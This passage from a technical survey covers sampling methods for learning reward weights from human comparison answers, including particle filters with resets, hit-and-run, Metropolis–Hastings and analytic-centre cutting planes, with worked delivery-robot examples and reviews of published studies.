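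The moves require the program to store every answer and check it again for each particle. Here an answer is a constraint direction and a check is one dot product, so this takes far less computation than it does in many other applications. With ten features, 2,500 particles and 16 answers, one round of moves takes 40,000 dot products, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second. So there is little reason to accept the bias of plain jitter when rewards are linear.

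Even unbiased moves need a surviving particle to start from. If the last answer eliminates every particle, the program has to find a point in the feasible region by other means. Resampling and moving the particles while dozens still survive helps prevent this. The program can also apply a very informative answer in stages, first with a soft likelihood and then with sharper ones, moving the particles between stages.

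### A filter for what a person believes

In Lee and colleagues' filter, each particle is a belief that a human student might hold about the robot's reward. Demonstrations and wrong test answers both update the particles' weights.

The update uses the combination of uniform and von Mises–Fisher parts from the previous section, with κ = 2, which Lee and colleagues chose because it worked well in practice. This value makes the update very soft. If the two parts meet at the boundary, a particle directly opposite the constraint direction keeps 14 per cent of its mass before normalisation. With three features and a uniform belief, one constraint leaves 30 per cent of the belief on the wrong side and reduces the effective size by only about 18 per cent.

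When the effective sample size drops below a threshold, the filter combines systematic resampling with KLD-resampling and adds Gaussian noise to the resampled particles. Lee and colleagues describe this as a balance between resampling too little, which leaves a few particles with nearly all the mass, and resampling too much, which crowds the particles together so that they can't follow a later change in the student's beliefs.

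Crowding matters when a student who seemed to understand the trade-off suddenly gives an answer inconsistent with almost every particle. The filter handles this with a reset rule, which adds up the masses after step 2 and before normalisation. If the total is below a threshold, few particles fit the new answer, so the filter spreads trial particles evenly over the half-space that fits it and uses the KLD rule to work out how many it needs. It then draws that many from the update distribution and adds them to the existing particles. Lee and colleagues took the idea from robot localisation, where a robot must work out its position again after someone has picked it up and moved it.

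The total has to be calculated before normalisation because normalising would hide the conflict, as in the example where every particle contradicted the answer. The total must also start from one at each step. In Lee and colleagues' pseudocode, the unnormalised masses carry over to the next answer. Implemented as written, the total would shrink with every answer and eventually trigger a reset without any conflict.

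A reset suits a student who may have misunderstood or forgotten a lesson, but it can do harm when answers are noiseless. The answer about four extra steps had a probability of only 7 per cent, so a hard cut would reduce the total to 0.07. With a threshold of 0.1, this correct answer would trigger a reset. If the new particles were then spread evenly over the half-circle that fits this answer, 93 per cent of them would conflict with the earlier answer about two steps. A designer who trusts all the answers should check new particles against every one of them.

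*Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (2019) derives resets from Bayes' rule by assuming that the quantity being learned can change at any time. Each particle then resets with a probability that rises with how surprising the observation is. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance before each answer that the respondent's weights have changed, and that an answer has a probability of 50 per cent under the prior but only 2 per cent under the current belief. The probability of a change is then

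0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20,

so about a fifth of the particles should reset. This avoids an arbitrary threshold but requires an estimate of how often people change. If the weights never change, the probability is always zero, and a reset can only be a repair for a poor sample.

The robot also needs a few beliefs from the filter to plan its lessons. For each one, it computes the route that a student with that belief would expect, and looks for a demonstration that would surprise the student. Neighbouring particles usually give the same route, so Lee and colleagues choose 25 that are spread out. They first resample a copy of the filter, which removes most of the improbable particles, and then repeatedly add the particle farthest from those already chosen. The largest distance from any resampled particle to its nearest chosen one is at most twice the minimum possible with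 25 particles.

On the delivery robot's arc, a selection that starts at three steps per patch would next pick the ends of the arc (two, then four), and then about 2.4. These picks cover the range of opinions but don't reflect how probable each one is, so the designer shouldn't use them to compute an average.

To save time, Lee and colleagues computed the best behaviour in advance for 2,500 directions on the sphere and matched each particle to the nearest one. With three features, a particle is typically about two degrees from the nearest direction. The same number of directions would cover the sphere very sparsely if there were ten features.

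### The teaching study

Lee and colleagues tested their teaching method online with 206 recruits and analysed the results of 204, 68 in each of three groups. Participants learned how a robot behaves in a delivery task and in a harder task with a skateboard, then predicted its route in six new environments per task. The open-loop group saw only demonstrations. The partial-loop group also took tests and received the correct answers. The full-loop group also received extra demonstrations and further tests after mistakes, until they applied the missed idea correctly. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all groups, 11 for delivery and 22 for the skateboard.

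The outcome was regret, here the reward that the robot would lose by taking the participant's route instead of the best one.

| Group | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Full loop | 0.24 |
| Partial loop | 0.29 |
| Open loop | 0.42 |

Regret was 43 per cent lower with the full loop than with the open loop, a statistically significant difference. The partial loop didn't differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit came from the skateboard task, where regret was 0.33 with the full loop and 0.62 with the open loop. Lee and colleagues also scored each prediction as right or wrong, and found no significant results with that coarser measure. Participants' ratings of their understanding didn't differ between the groups.

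The study tests the whole teaching loop, not the filter alone. The full and open loops differ in tests, feedback, extra demonstrations and the use of the filter to choose them, and any of these could have lowered regret. To isolate the filter, the researchers would have needed a group that received the same kinds of tests and extra lessons with a simpler model of the student. They could also have compared the filter's predictions with participants' answers. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* doesn't isolate the filter's effect either, because it uses the filter to prepare one fixed set of lessons for everyone.

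*Modeling human learning of demonstration-based explanations for user-centric explainable AI* (Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a test. It adapts the filter to simulate students and adds an "understanding factor", the share of the update distribution that lies on the correct side of a constraint. At a factor of 1, the student makes a hard cut. Lee and colleagues' update, with κ = 2 and three features, corresponds to about 0.7. In the adapted model, the factor rises after each test on a concept and returns to its starting value for the next concept. Jayaraman and colleagues tuned the factor by hand for each of four participants from a user study of open and closed teaching loops, to match their final test scores. The simulations came close to those scores, which shows that the model is flexible but not that it can predict how a new student will learn.

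### Mirenzi and Admoni's filter

Mirenzi and Admoni return to a robot that learns a reward from comparisons. They call its soft update spherical-cap reweighting. In their simulations with different numbers of features, the robot uses 250 particles per feature, or 2,500 for ten features and 7,500 for thirty. In their study with people, which had nine features, it uses 2,000.

They don't state the factor by which it lowers the masses of particles that contradict an answer, or whether that factor depends on the distance from the boundary. They also don't describe a resampling rule, jitter or a reset. The depletion table shows that the factor alone can determine whether 2,500 particles have an effective sample size of 7 or 463 after 16 answers.

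If the initial particles were drawn uniformly from the sphere, the simulation must also have generated new directions. The expected alignment φ is an average of the particles' cosines with w*, so it can't exceed the cosine of the best particle. With thirty features, about one random direction in 30 million has a cosine of at least 0.8 with w*, so a fixed sample of 7,500 would almost never contain one. Yet the simulated robot reached an average alignment of 0.8. With ten features, a fixed sample of 2,500 would contain about four such directions, and nearly all the probability mass would have to end up on them for the average to reach 0.8.

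Because of the missing details, another programmer who followed the published description could get a different number of rounds per feature from the one reported. A softer factor slows learning, and strong jitter lowers φ directly. The comparison between teachers and a robot that picks its own questions is probably less sensitive to those details, because all conditions use the same kind of filter. It could still change if the filter handles balanced answers better than a teacher's very informative ones, which eliminate more particles at once.

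## Drawing samples from the feasible region

A particle filter carries its sample from one answer to the next, so errors in the sample can carry over. The designer can instead store the answers and draw a new sample from the posterior after each new answer. The main difficulty is finding points in the feasible region once it is small.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest method is to draw directions uniformly from the sphere and keep only those consistent with every answer. The kept directions are independent and exactly uniform on the feasible region R, and the fraction kept estimates σ(R). After the first two delivery answers, about one draw in 29 is kept.

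Once the answers have given b bits of information, a fraction 2^(−b) of draws survives. After 16 bits, only one draw in 65,536 survives, so 1,000 samples take about 66 million draws. A computer can still manage this, because it can discard a draw at the first answer the draw contradicts. If each answer halves the region, the program checks about two answers per draw on average. But Mirenzi and Admoni's simulated robot with thirty features needed 48 rounds. If each round had given one bit, only one draw in 280 trillion would survive.

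### Metropolis–Hastings in the unit ball

The Metropolis–Hastings moves that separate copied particles can also produce a whole sample from a single starting point. The steps for hard or soft updates are as follows.

1. Start at a weight vector w with positive posterior density.
2. Propose a new vector w′ by adding a random step that is as likely as its reverse.
3. Move to w′ with probability min(1, p(w′)/p(w)), where p is the posterior density. Otherwise stay at w and record it again.
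4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The constant P(y) in Bayes' rule cancels out of the ratio, so the program needs only the prior and the likelihoods. To see that the posterior stays unchanged, suppose that w is already a draw from it. The flow of probability from w to w′ is then proportional to

p(w) · min(1, p(w′)/p(w)) = min(p(w), p(w′)),

which is the same in the other direction. The flows between any two points cancel.

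The program rejects most large steps in a narrow region, and small steps take a long time to cross a wide one. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* therefore uses adaptive Metropolis, which Haario, Saksman and Tamminen published in 2001. It draws each random step from a normal distribution whose covariance is that of all earlier points, multiplied by 2.4²/d, plus a small constant that prevents the steps from collapsing to zero. If the belief is narrow on mud and wide on recharging, the steps soon become smaller for mud and larger for recharging. The usual convergence proof doesn't cover proposals that depend on the chain's whole history, but Haario and his colleagues proved that adaptive Metropolis converges for bounded densities on bounded sets, such as the unit ball.

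The posterior in the ball is log-concave under the clipped exponential likelihood, which means that its logarithm is a concave function. For one answer with feature difference Δ,

log min(1, exp(w·Δ)) = min(0, w·Δ).

The smaller of two linear functions is concave, and adding concave functions preserves concavity, so the sum is concave for any number of answers. The uniform prior adds a constant inside the ball and minus infinity outside it, which keeps the sum concave because the ball is convex. Sadigh and colleagues already used a log-concave distribution to represent the belief in 2017.

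A log-concave density can't have two separate peaks, so a chain that makes only small moves can't get stuck on a lower one. The zero vector always maximizes the posterior, so the program can start there even when the answers contradict each other.

The logistic likelihood is also log-concave, so clipping isn't needed for this property. A fixed error rate, however, can produce several peaks. In the earlier example with one wrong answer, the three answers required exchange rates of at least 2, at least 4 and at most 3.5. Rates between 2 and 3.5 or above 4 contradict one answer, but rates between 3.5 and 4 contradict two. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the density in this gap is 1/19 of the density on either side.

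### Proposals that ignore the shrinking region

In *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, Oh, Lee and Ok (2024) learn how much a person values qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in a language model's responses. The weights on these qualities are non-negative and sum to one. They also use Metropolis–Hastings, but draw each proposal uniformly from all allowed weights, regardless of the chain's current position. They discard the first 50,000 steps and then keep every tenth point.

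Under hard cuts, such a proposal is accepted as rarely as a draw in rejection sampling. After 16 bits of information, the chain has a 47 per cent chance of not moving in its first 50,000 steps. It moves an average of 0.15 times in the next 10,000 steps, which should provide 1,000 samples, so the program would usually return 1,000 copies of a single vector.

Oh and colleagues assume a fixed error rate, which delays this problem but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the rate is 10 per cent and the two possible answers to each question are equally likely beforehand. Each answer then multiplies the density of the weights that agree with it by 1.8. After 20 answers, weights that agree with all of them have about 127,000 times their prior density, and a chain at such a point accepts about one proposal in 127,000.

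The method nevertheless worked well in simulations with three features, where the learned weights mispredicted fewer than 1 per cent of comparisons after 20 error-free answers. The samples served only to choose questions from a pool of 1,000 pairs, which limits how far the belief can narrow. Uniform proposals can also jump between the separate peaks that a fixed error rate can create.

### Hit-and-run

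Hit-and-run, which Smith introduced in 1984, chooses a random line through the current point and computes how far it can move along that line without leaving the region. Each step from a point w inside the region has three parts.

1. Draw a direction u uniformly from the unit sphere.
2. Find every t for which w + tu satisfies all the answers and stays inside the unit ball.
3. Draw t uniformly from this interval and move to w + tu.

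In part 2, answer i requires

a_i·w + t(a_i·u) ≥ 0.

If a_i·u is positive, t must be at least −(a_i·w)/(a_i·u). If a_i·u is negative, t can be at most that value. The ball limits t to the range

−w·u ± √((w·u)² + 1 − ‖w‖²).

Because the region is convex, the allowed values form a single interval.

Suppose the delivery robot's chain is at (−0.6, −0.2), where one mud patch is as bad as three steps. The random direction is (0, 1), so only the weight on steps changes.

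| Constraint | Condition on t | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Two extra steps over one patch | 0.6 + 2(−0.2 + t) ≥ 0 | t ≥ −0.1 |
| One patch over four extra steps | −0.6 − 4(−0.2 + t) ≥ 0 | t ≤ 0.05 |
| Unit ball | 0.36 + (−0.2 + t)² ≤ 1 | −0.6 ≤ t ≤ 1 |

The allowed interval runs from −0.1 to 0.05, and the exchange rates at its ends are two and four. If the program draws t = −0.04, the next point is (−0.6, −0.24), with an exchange rate of 2.5. The program never rejects a draw, however small the region is.

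The chain leaves the uniform distribution unchanged for the same reason as Metropolis–Hastings. The density of a move from x to y is proportional to

1 / (ℓ · ‖x − y‖^(d−1)),

where ℓ is the length of the allowed interval on the line through both points. Swapping x and y changes nothing, so the flows cancel.

For soft updates, the program draws t from the posterior restricted to the line. *Quantitative Convergence of Hit-and-Run Beyond Log-Concavity via Variational Hypocoercivity* (Lörler and Oberdörster, 2026) defines the method in this general form. Under the clipped exponential, the log density along a line is piecewise linear, with at most one bend per answer, so the program can draw t exactly.

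### From the ball to the sphere

Hit-and-run produces points inside the ball, but R lies on the sphere. Under hard cuts, dividing each point by its length solves this, as the following proof shows.

Let w be uniform on the part of the cone that lies in the ball, and let A be any part of R. The direction w/‖w‖ lies in A exactly when w = su for some u in A and some length s between 0 and 1. All these points satisfy the answers, because they lie in the cone. Their volume is

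area(A) × ∫₀¹ s^(d−1) ds = area(A)/d.

By the same formula, the volume of the whole region is area(R)/d. The probability that the direction lies in A is the ratio of the two volumes, area(A)/area(R), so the direction is uniformly distributed on R.

Each draw's length is also independent of its direction. So apart from sampling error, the average of the draws points the same way whether or not the program normalises them first.

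With soft updates, the proof fails because the likelihood L(su) changes with s. In the ball, a direction u has a probability proportional to

∫₀¹ s^(d−1) L(su) ds,

whereas a belief on the sphere uses L(u) alone. Take a direction 10 degrees on the wrong side of an answer with ‖Δ‖ = 10. On the sphere, the clipped exponential multiplies its probability by 0.18. Averaged over the ball's lengths, the factor is 0.34 with two features and 0.21 with ten. Normalised draws from the ball therefore give too much probability to directions that contradict the answers, if the designer wants the belief on the sphere. The gap is smaller with ten features because most of the ball's volume is then close to its surface.

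### Other walks

The ball walk proposes a point drawn uniformly from a small ball around the current point and stays put if the proposal violates a constraint. According to *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (Zhang, 2026), the ball walk's analysis and implementation both depend on a suitable radius, whereas hit-and-run has no radius to choose. *Hit-and-run mixing via localization schemes* (Chen and Eldan, 2022) points out that the ball walk is slow if it starts in a corner, while hit-and-run mixes rapidly from any interior point.

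Dikin-type walks adapt the shape of each proposal to the nearby walls. At a point w, the basic Dikin walk uses the ellipsoid of points w′ that satisfy

Σ_i [a_i·(w′ − w)]² / (a_i·w)² ≤ ρ².

The closer a constraint boundary is, the smaller its denominator and the less the proposal can move toward it. If ρ is less than one, the whole ellipsoid lies inside the feasible region. The ellipsoid's shape differs from point to point, which the program corrects for with a Metropolis–Hastings acceptance rule.

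*Fast MCMC Sampling Algorithms on Polytopes* (Chen, Dwivedi and Wainwright, 2017) proposes two algorithms, the Vaidya walk and the John walk, for sampling from polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat sides. Non-negative weights that sum to one form a polytope, but a cone inside a ball doesn't, because the ball is curved. The designer could replace the ball with the box from −1 to 1. Normalised draws would then favour directions toward the box's corners, unless the program gave each normalised draw u a mass proportional to (max_j |u_j|)^d.

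Elliptical slice sampling suits cones better. In *Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints* (2019), Gessner and colleagues use it for a standard normal distribution restricted by linear inequalities. From a point x₀ that satisfies them, the program draws a new standard normal vector ν and forms the ellipse

x(θ) = x₀ cos θ + ν sin θ.

Elliptical slice sampling finds the angles where the ellipse x(θ) = x₀ cos θ + ν sin θ crosses a constraint, identifies the allowed intervals and draws θ uniformly from them. If x₀ and ν are independent standard normal vectors, x(θ) has a standard normal distribution for every angle. *Efficient sampling for Gaussian linear regression with arbitrary priors* (2018) uses this fact to explain why the method preserves the normal distribution.

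A standard normal vector has a uniform direction, so normalising the draws gives the uniform distribution on R under hard cuts. Elliptical slice sampling needs neither a ball nor a step size. *A Fast, Robust Elliptical Slice Sampling Implementation for Linearly Truncated Multivariate Normal* (2024) gives an algorithm that finds the allowed intervals for m general linear constraints in time proportional to m log m. A cone is even easier because each answer allows exactly half of the ellipse's angles, including θ = 0, so the allowed angles form a single interval and the program only needs the nearest limit on each side. In the delivery example, x₀ = (−0.6, −0.2) and ν = (0, 1) give allowed angles from −5.7 to 2.9 degrees. The tangents of these limits are −0.1 and 0.05, the ends of the earlier interval.

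A sampler can also avoid the mismatch between the ball and the sphere by staying on the sphere. From a unit vector w, it draws a random unit vector v perpendicular to w and moves along the great circle w cos θ + v sin θ. It draws θ uniformly from the allowed arc for hard cuts, or in proportion to the likelihood along the circle for soft updates.

Coordinate hit-and-run changes one weight at a time, as in the worked step above. If the program stores every a_i·w, it needs only one multiplication per answer to find the limits, instead of a full dot product. *On the mixing time of coordinate Hit-and-Run* (2020) and *Convergence of Gibbs Sampling* (2020) give conditions under which the number of steps this walk needs to converge also grows only polynomially. The walk can be slow in a narrow diagonal region, because every move along an axis soon reaches the boundary.

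### Mixing times

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within ε of its target in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. The mixing time depends on the starting distribution, which is called M-warm if its density is at most M times the target density everywhere.

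Proofs about how fast a chain converges often involve checking for bottlenecks, which make it hard for the chain to leave part of the region. *Convergence of Gibbs Sampling* defines the conductance of a set as the probability that a chain already following its target distribution leaves the set on its next step, given that it is currently in the set. If every set that holds at most half of the probability has high conductance, the chain can't stay in one part of the region for long.

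Zhang states the main results for uniform distributions on convex bodies in n dimensions. If the body contains a ball of radius r and fits inside a ball of radius R₀, Lovász and Vempala's bound for hit-and-run from an M-warm start is

O(n² (R₀/r)² log(M/ε)).

They also proved a polynomial bound for starting from any single interior point. This case needs its own theorem because a single point isn't M-warm for any finite M. According to Lörler and Oberdörster, Lovász had already shown that the dependence on n, R₀ and r is the best possible.

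This growth is much slower than that of rejection sampling. With ten features, if the region left after 16 bits is round, it still extends 21 degrees from its centre. The corresponding part of the unit ball contains a ball of radius 0.27 and fits inside one of radius 0.54, so the ratio of the radii is two. The half-ball left by the first answer has the same ratio, so the bound hasn't increased, apart from any effect of a different start. Between the first and the sixteenth bit, the expected number of draws that rejection sampling needs for each accepted sample grows by a factor of 32,768.

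Other theorems assume that the body is isotropic, meaning that its uniform distribution has mean zero and identity covariance. Chen and Eldan's bound grows only as n² times the square of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits constant, which measures how severe a bottleneck such a body can have. But the bound also contains the factor (M/ε)¹¹, which is about 2 × 10²⁵ when M = 2 and ε = 0.01. Zhang reduces the dependence on M/ε to log³(M/ε), which is about 150 for the same values.

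In August 2026, Zhang called it an open conjecture that the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits constant stays bounded. In November, Lörler and Oberdörster cited recent proofs of the conjecture. If the constant is bounded, Zhang's bound is O(n² log³(M/ε)).

For polytopes with m constraints in d dimensions, Chen and colleagues bound the number of steps that three random walks need from a warm start. The bounds don't depend on how thin the region is. They are O(md) for the Dikin walk, O(m^0.5 d^1.5) for the Vaidya walk and O(d^2.5 log⁴(m/d)) for the John walk. With ten features, 16 answers and the 20 sides of a box, m is 36, so the Vaidya bound is smaller than the Dikin bound by a factor of √(36/10), or 1.9, if we ignore the unknown constants. A Vaidya step can take up to twice as much computation, so the gain could disappear with so few answers.

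Most of these theorems apply only to log-concave targets, which rules out a belief with separate peaks. Lörler and Oberdörster prove bounds for some other targets, including a long normal distribution bent into a semicircle. Their theorem requires a smooth density that is positive everywhere, so it doesn't cover hard cuts or the steps that a fixed error rate produces.

### Thin regions and rounding

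Real feasible regions are rarely round. In the delivery example, the first two answers leave a wedge 12.5 degrees wide, for which R₀/r is about 5. After the teacher's two lessons with ten patches, the wedge is 1.1 degrees wide and the ratio is about 50, which makes Lovász and Vempala's bound roughly a hundred times larger. Most random lines through a thin wedge reach its boundary after a short distance, so the chain moves along the wedge in small steps.

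Rounding stretches the region before sampling. A linear map multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so uniform draws from the stretched region are still uniform after the program maps them back. Stretching the 1.1-degree wedge fiftyfold across its width makes it about as wide as it is long. *On the mixing time of coordinate Hit-and-Run* notes that a suitable map, combined with a shift, can always bring the ratio down to the order of n. If the designer ignores a tiny share of the volume, the ratio can be close to √n.

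The program can estimate the covariance of the weights from a trial run. It then draws the directions u from a normal distribution with that covariance and rescales them to length one, so most lines run along the region's length. Lörler and Oberdörster note that hit-and-run can use any distribution of directions. The simplest safe procedure is to fix the covariance before recording samples and discard the trial run. The program should also undo any stretching before it normalises the draws, because the proof for the sphere relies on the original ball.

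### Burn-in and convergence checks

The theorems leave out constants, so a designer can't use them to work out how many steps to run. Designers usually discard the early steps, called the burn-in, and keep only some of the later points. Oh and colleagues, for example, discard 50,000 steps and then keep every tenth point. No fixed number of steps suits every stage of learning, because the region changes with each answer.

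Hard cuts offer a good way to start. If the previous sample was uniform on the old region, the points that satisfy the new answer are already uniform on the new one. The program can start each chain from a random survivor and needs no burn-in in principle. If none survives, a linear program can find an interior point by maximising s subject to

a_i·w ≥ s for every answer i, and −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1 for every feature j.

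The program can scale the result to fit inside the ball. A chain from this single point does need a burn-in.

A common check is to run several chains from widely separated points and compare the variation between them with the variation within each. This is usually summarized by the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which approaches one as the chains' results become similar, and many analysts require a value below 1.01. Chains that start close together can give similar results before any of them has crossed a thin region, so the starting points should include the region's far ends. The program should also estimate the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would give equally precise estimates.

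The designer can test the chain on cases with a known answer. After the first few questions, they can compare it with rejection sampling, which still takes little compute. They can also use the delivery robot with a recharging feature. If no question involves recharging, the recharging weight of the normalised draws should stay uniform between −1 and 1, however narrow the wedge becomes. A chain that hasn't travelled along the whole wedge won't produce this uniform distribution.

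Unlike rejection sampling, a chain doesn't directly measure the size of R. The program can still keep a running total of bits, because the share of the previous sample that agrees with a new answer estimates 1 − V. Zhang describes volume algorithms that similarly link a known distribution to the target through a series of ratios.

### Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), Bıyık and Sadigh ran one of the early large tests of sampled beliefs about reward weights. After each batch of ten answers, they drew 1,000 weight vectors with adaptive Metropolis. They used these samples to score 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, kept the 200 most informative, and chose ten dissimilar pairs from those for the next batch of questions.

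A sample of 1,000 is enough to choose questions, provided that its points are nearly independent. For a balanced question, the standard error of the estimated split is 1.6 percentage points, and a question that is off balance by this much loses less than 0.001 bits of information. The convergence guarantee in the paper does not account for sampling error.

The tasks were an artificial linear system and five simulated robots or vehicles. In the linear system, with noisy respondents and results averaged over ten runs, choosing questions one at a time required the fewest questions. Successive elimination, the best batch method, came next. It repeatedly takes the two most similar candidate questions and removes the less informative one. Random questions did worst.

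Choosing questions separately was much slower, as the table shows.

| Task | One at a time, 2018 | Batches, 2018 | One at a time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 s | 5.5 s | 36 s |
| Lunar lander | 177 s | 4.1 s | 69 s |
| Mountain car | 96 s | 3.8 s | not tested |
| Swimmer | 189 s | 4.1 s | 146 s |
| Ball tossing | 149 s | 3.9 s | 46 s |

Times are in seconds per question, and the 2018 batches use successive elimination. The last column comes from *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, which kept the same sampler and the same 1,000 samples but chose questions by information gain. Its batches took about three to four seconds per question. It tested 100 random reward functions per task with noiseless respondents. A new batch method that balances informativeness and variety learned fastest in every task except the lunar lander.

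The 2024 paper partly attributes the single-question method's slowness to adaptive Metropolis, but the table suggests that much of the time was spent on something other than sampling, probably the search for the best pair of trajectories. The swimmer has three features and driving has four, so sampling should take no longer for the swimmer, yet each swimmer question took four times as long as a driving question in the 2024 paper. The single-question method searched over continuous actions, while the batch methods chose from a fixed list.

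Bıyık and Sadigh also asked ten people to answer 150 questions in each of two tasks. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for ball tossing. Two had unusual views about collisions, and one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The samples for these two were more spread out, reflecting less certainty about their preferences.

A later paper, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), uses demonstrations first and then comparisons. Each demonstration multiplies the density by exp(β w·f(ξ)), where β represents the demonstrator's reliability. The logarithm of this factor is linear in w, so the posterior remains log-concave and the same samplers apply. Participants trained a seven-joint robot arm in about 30 minutes. The 2024 paper reports that some of them raised concerns about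 the method's speed.

The simulations with noiseless respondents still used soft updates, so the choice of likelihood matters. Oh and colleagues prove that a logistic likelihood can lead to the wrong weights even if every answer is correct. In their example, all the allowed weights imply the correct answer to nearly every question. Each of these answers still favours the weights that give it the highest probability, and together they outweigh the answer to the one question that separates the candidates. The clipped exponential avoids this because it gives the same likelihood to all weights that agree with an answer.

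### Cost per answer

A fair comparison with a particle filter uses the same sample size. The table counts the dot products needed after the sixteenth answer, with ten features, 2,500 samples and 16 balanced hard cuts. For hit-and-run, it uses d² = 100 steps between recorded points, which follows the growth in Zhang's bound but isn't guaranteed to be enough.

| Method | Dot products |
|---|---|
| Particle filter, updating masses only | 2,500 |
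| Particle filter with one round of moves | 42,500 |
| Hit-and-run, new sample | 4 million |
| Rejection sampling, new sample | 330 million |

Hit-and-run needs about a hundred times as many operations as a filter with moves, but its four million dot products of ten-dimensional vectors take well under a second in compiled code, less time than a person needs to watch two trajectories. The filter that needs the fewest operations on average has no particles left after this many cuts, so its speed is of little use.

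The filter is a better choice when the program must update many beliefs at once or when each likelihood takes a lot of computation. Otherwise, the designer can combine the two methods by using hit-and-run to move each particle that survives an answer. One step per particle takes about as much computation as the filter's own round of moves, and the designer can add steps until the convergence checks pass.

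## Centres, ellipsoids and Gaussians in place of samples

With ten features, a sample of 2,500 candidates takes 25,000 numbers, and the designer has to refresh it after every answer. A single weight vector takes ten numbers, and a vector with an ellipsoid around it takes 65. These summaries are quick to compute, but each loses some of the information in the answers.

### One consistent vector from a linear program

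The simplest summary is any single weight vector that fits all the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a linear program that can

find w such that w·Δ_k ≥ ε for every answer k, and |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ B,

where Δ_k is the feature difference for answer k. The margin ε excludes the zero vector, which would otherwise satisfy every constraint. It has to be small. With B = 1, the first two delivery answers leave no solution once ε exceeds 0.25, so a designer could mistake consistent answers for contradictory ones.

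The solution need not be unique, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note. With ε = 0.01, the solutions for the delivery robot fill a triangle whose corners have exchange rates of 2.03, 3.00 and 3.95 steps per patch. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, stops at a corner, so the designer may well get 2.03. A robot with that rate would cross two patches to save five steps, although the respondent would rather walk the five extra steps. The corner at exactly three is a coincidence. It would be at 2.18 if the first question had compared ten patches with twenty steps, which makes the same cut.

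### Centres and enclosing ellipsoids

A point in the middle of the region is a safer choice, but there are several ways to define the middle. Suppose the region consists of all w with a_i·w ≥ b_i for i = 1, …, m, where each a_i has length one. Then a_i·w − b_i is the distance from w to boundary i.

The centre of the largest inscribed ball is the point whose nearest boundary is as far away as possible. The linear program that finds a starting point for hit-and-run also finds this centre, if every boundary gets the same margin s. The centre may not be unique, because in a long region with parallel sides the ball can slide between the sides without touching the ends.

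The analytic centre takes all the boundaries into account. It minimises the log barrier

Φ(w) = −Σ_i log(a_i·w − b_i),

which is the same as maximising the product of the distances. The barrier goes to infinity at every boundary, so the minimum is always in the interior.

The volumetric centre minimises log det H(w), where

H(w) = Σ_i a_i a_iᵀ / (a_i·w − b_i)².

This matrix defines the ellipsoid of the Dikin walk, and the volumetric centre is the point where that ellipsoid has the largest volume. (Shi and Knox print the formula with a minus sign, which would have to be maximised.)

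For the delivery robot, we can use non-negative weights that sum to one, with p on mud avoided and 1 − p on steps saved. The two-step answer requires 3p − 2 ≥ 0 and the four-step answer requires 4 − 5p ≥ 0, so p lies between 0.667 and 0.8. The barrier, apart from a constant, is

Φ(p) = −log p − log(1 − p) − log(3p − 2) − log(4 − 5p).

Its derivative is zero at p = 0.728, so the analytic centre has an exchange rate of 0.728/0.272, or 2.68. The table also shows what happens if the designer adds the redundant answer that two extra steps are better than two patches.

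| Centre | Exchange rate | With the redundant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest inscribed ball | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Analytic | 2.68 | 2.81 |
| Volumetric | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Smallest enclosing ball | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The redundant answer moves the analytic centre because it adds a term to the barrier. It barely moves the volumetric centre because distant boundaries have little effect on H.

An ellipsoid around the region also shows how much uncertainty is left and in which directions. Sonnevend's ellipsoid is easy to compute once the analytic centre c is known. It contains every w with

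(w − c)ᵀ H(c) (w − c) ≤ m(m − 1),

and it always encloses the region. In the example, with four constraints, it reaches from an exchange rate of 1.3 to one of 7.9, although the answers allow only rates from two to four. Two of the constraints are the sign conditions, which the answers already imply. If the designer drops them, the ellipsoid fits the interval exactly, so it is worth removing redundant constraints first.

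### Cutting through the centre

The designer can also use a centre to choose the next question. In cutting-plane elicitation, the designer computes a centre, asks a question whose boundary passes through it, keeps the side that fits the answer, and repeats. The two options in such a question have equal reward under the centre's weights. For the delivery robot, a suitable question compares 25 patches with 67 extra steps. The respondent chooses the extra steps, which rules out every rate below 2.68 and removes 49 per cent of the uniform belief on the arc.

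Grünbaum showed in 1960 that a flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex region leaves at most 63 per cent of its volume on either side. If the belief is uniform over the region, every answer that makes such a cut therefore gives at least 0.66 bits. The centre of mass is hard to compute when there are many features, but the analytic and volumetric centres are substitutes that take less computation.

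Shi and Knox give a bound of O(n log κ) questions for both, citing earlier work on convex optimisation. Here n is the number of weights and

κ = nR/ε,

where R is the radius of the box that contains the initial region and ε is now the error tolerance. With ten weights, R = 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, κ is 200 and n log₂ κ is 76. A tolerance of 0.005 raises this to 110. The bound omits a constant factor, so these numbers aren't question counts, but they show that each tenfold gain in precision costs the same number of extra questions. Shi and Knox expect the analytic centre to be sufficient in most cases and recommend the volumetric centre when answers are very expensive, because it removes more volume per question.

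The bound assumes that the designer can build a pair of trajectories with any feature difference, which isn't possible in a town with few distinct routes. Shi and Knox avoid this limit by constructing imagined trajectories. They also suggest rounding the numbers to make them easier to read. Rounding to three patches against eight steps would move the cut from 2.68 to 2.67, which does no harm here, but if the region were much narrower, the same rounding could move the cut outside it.

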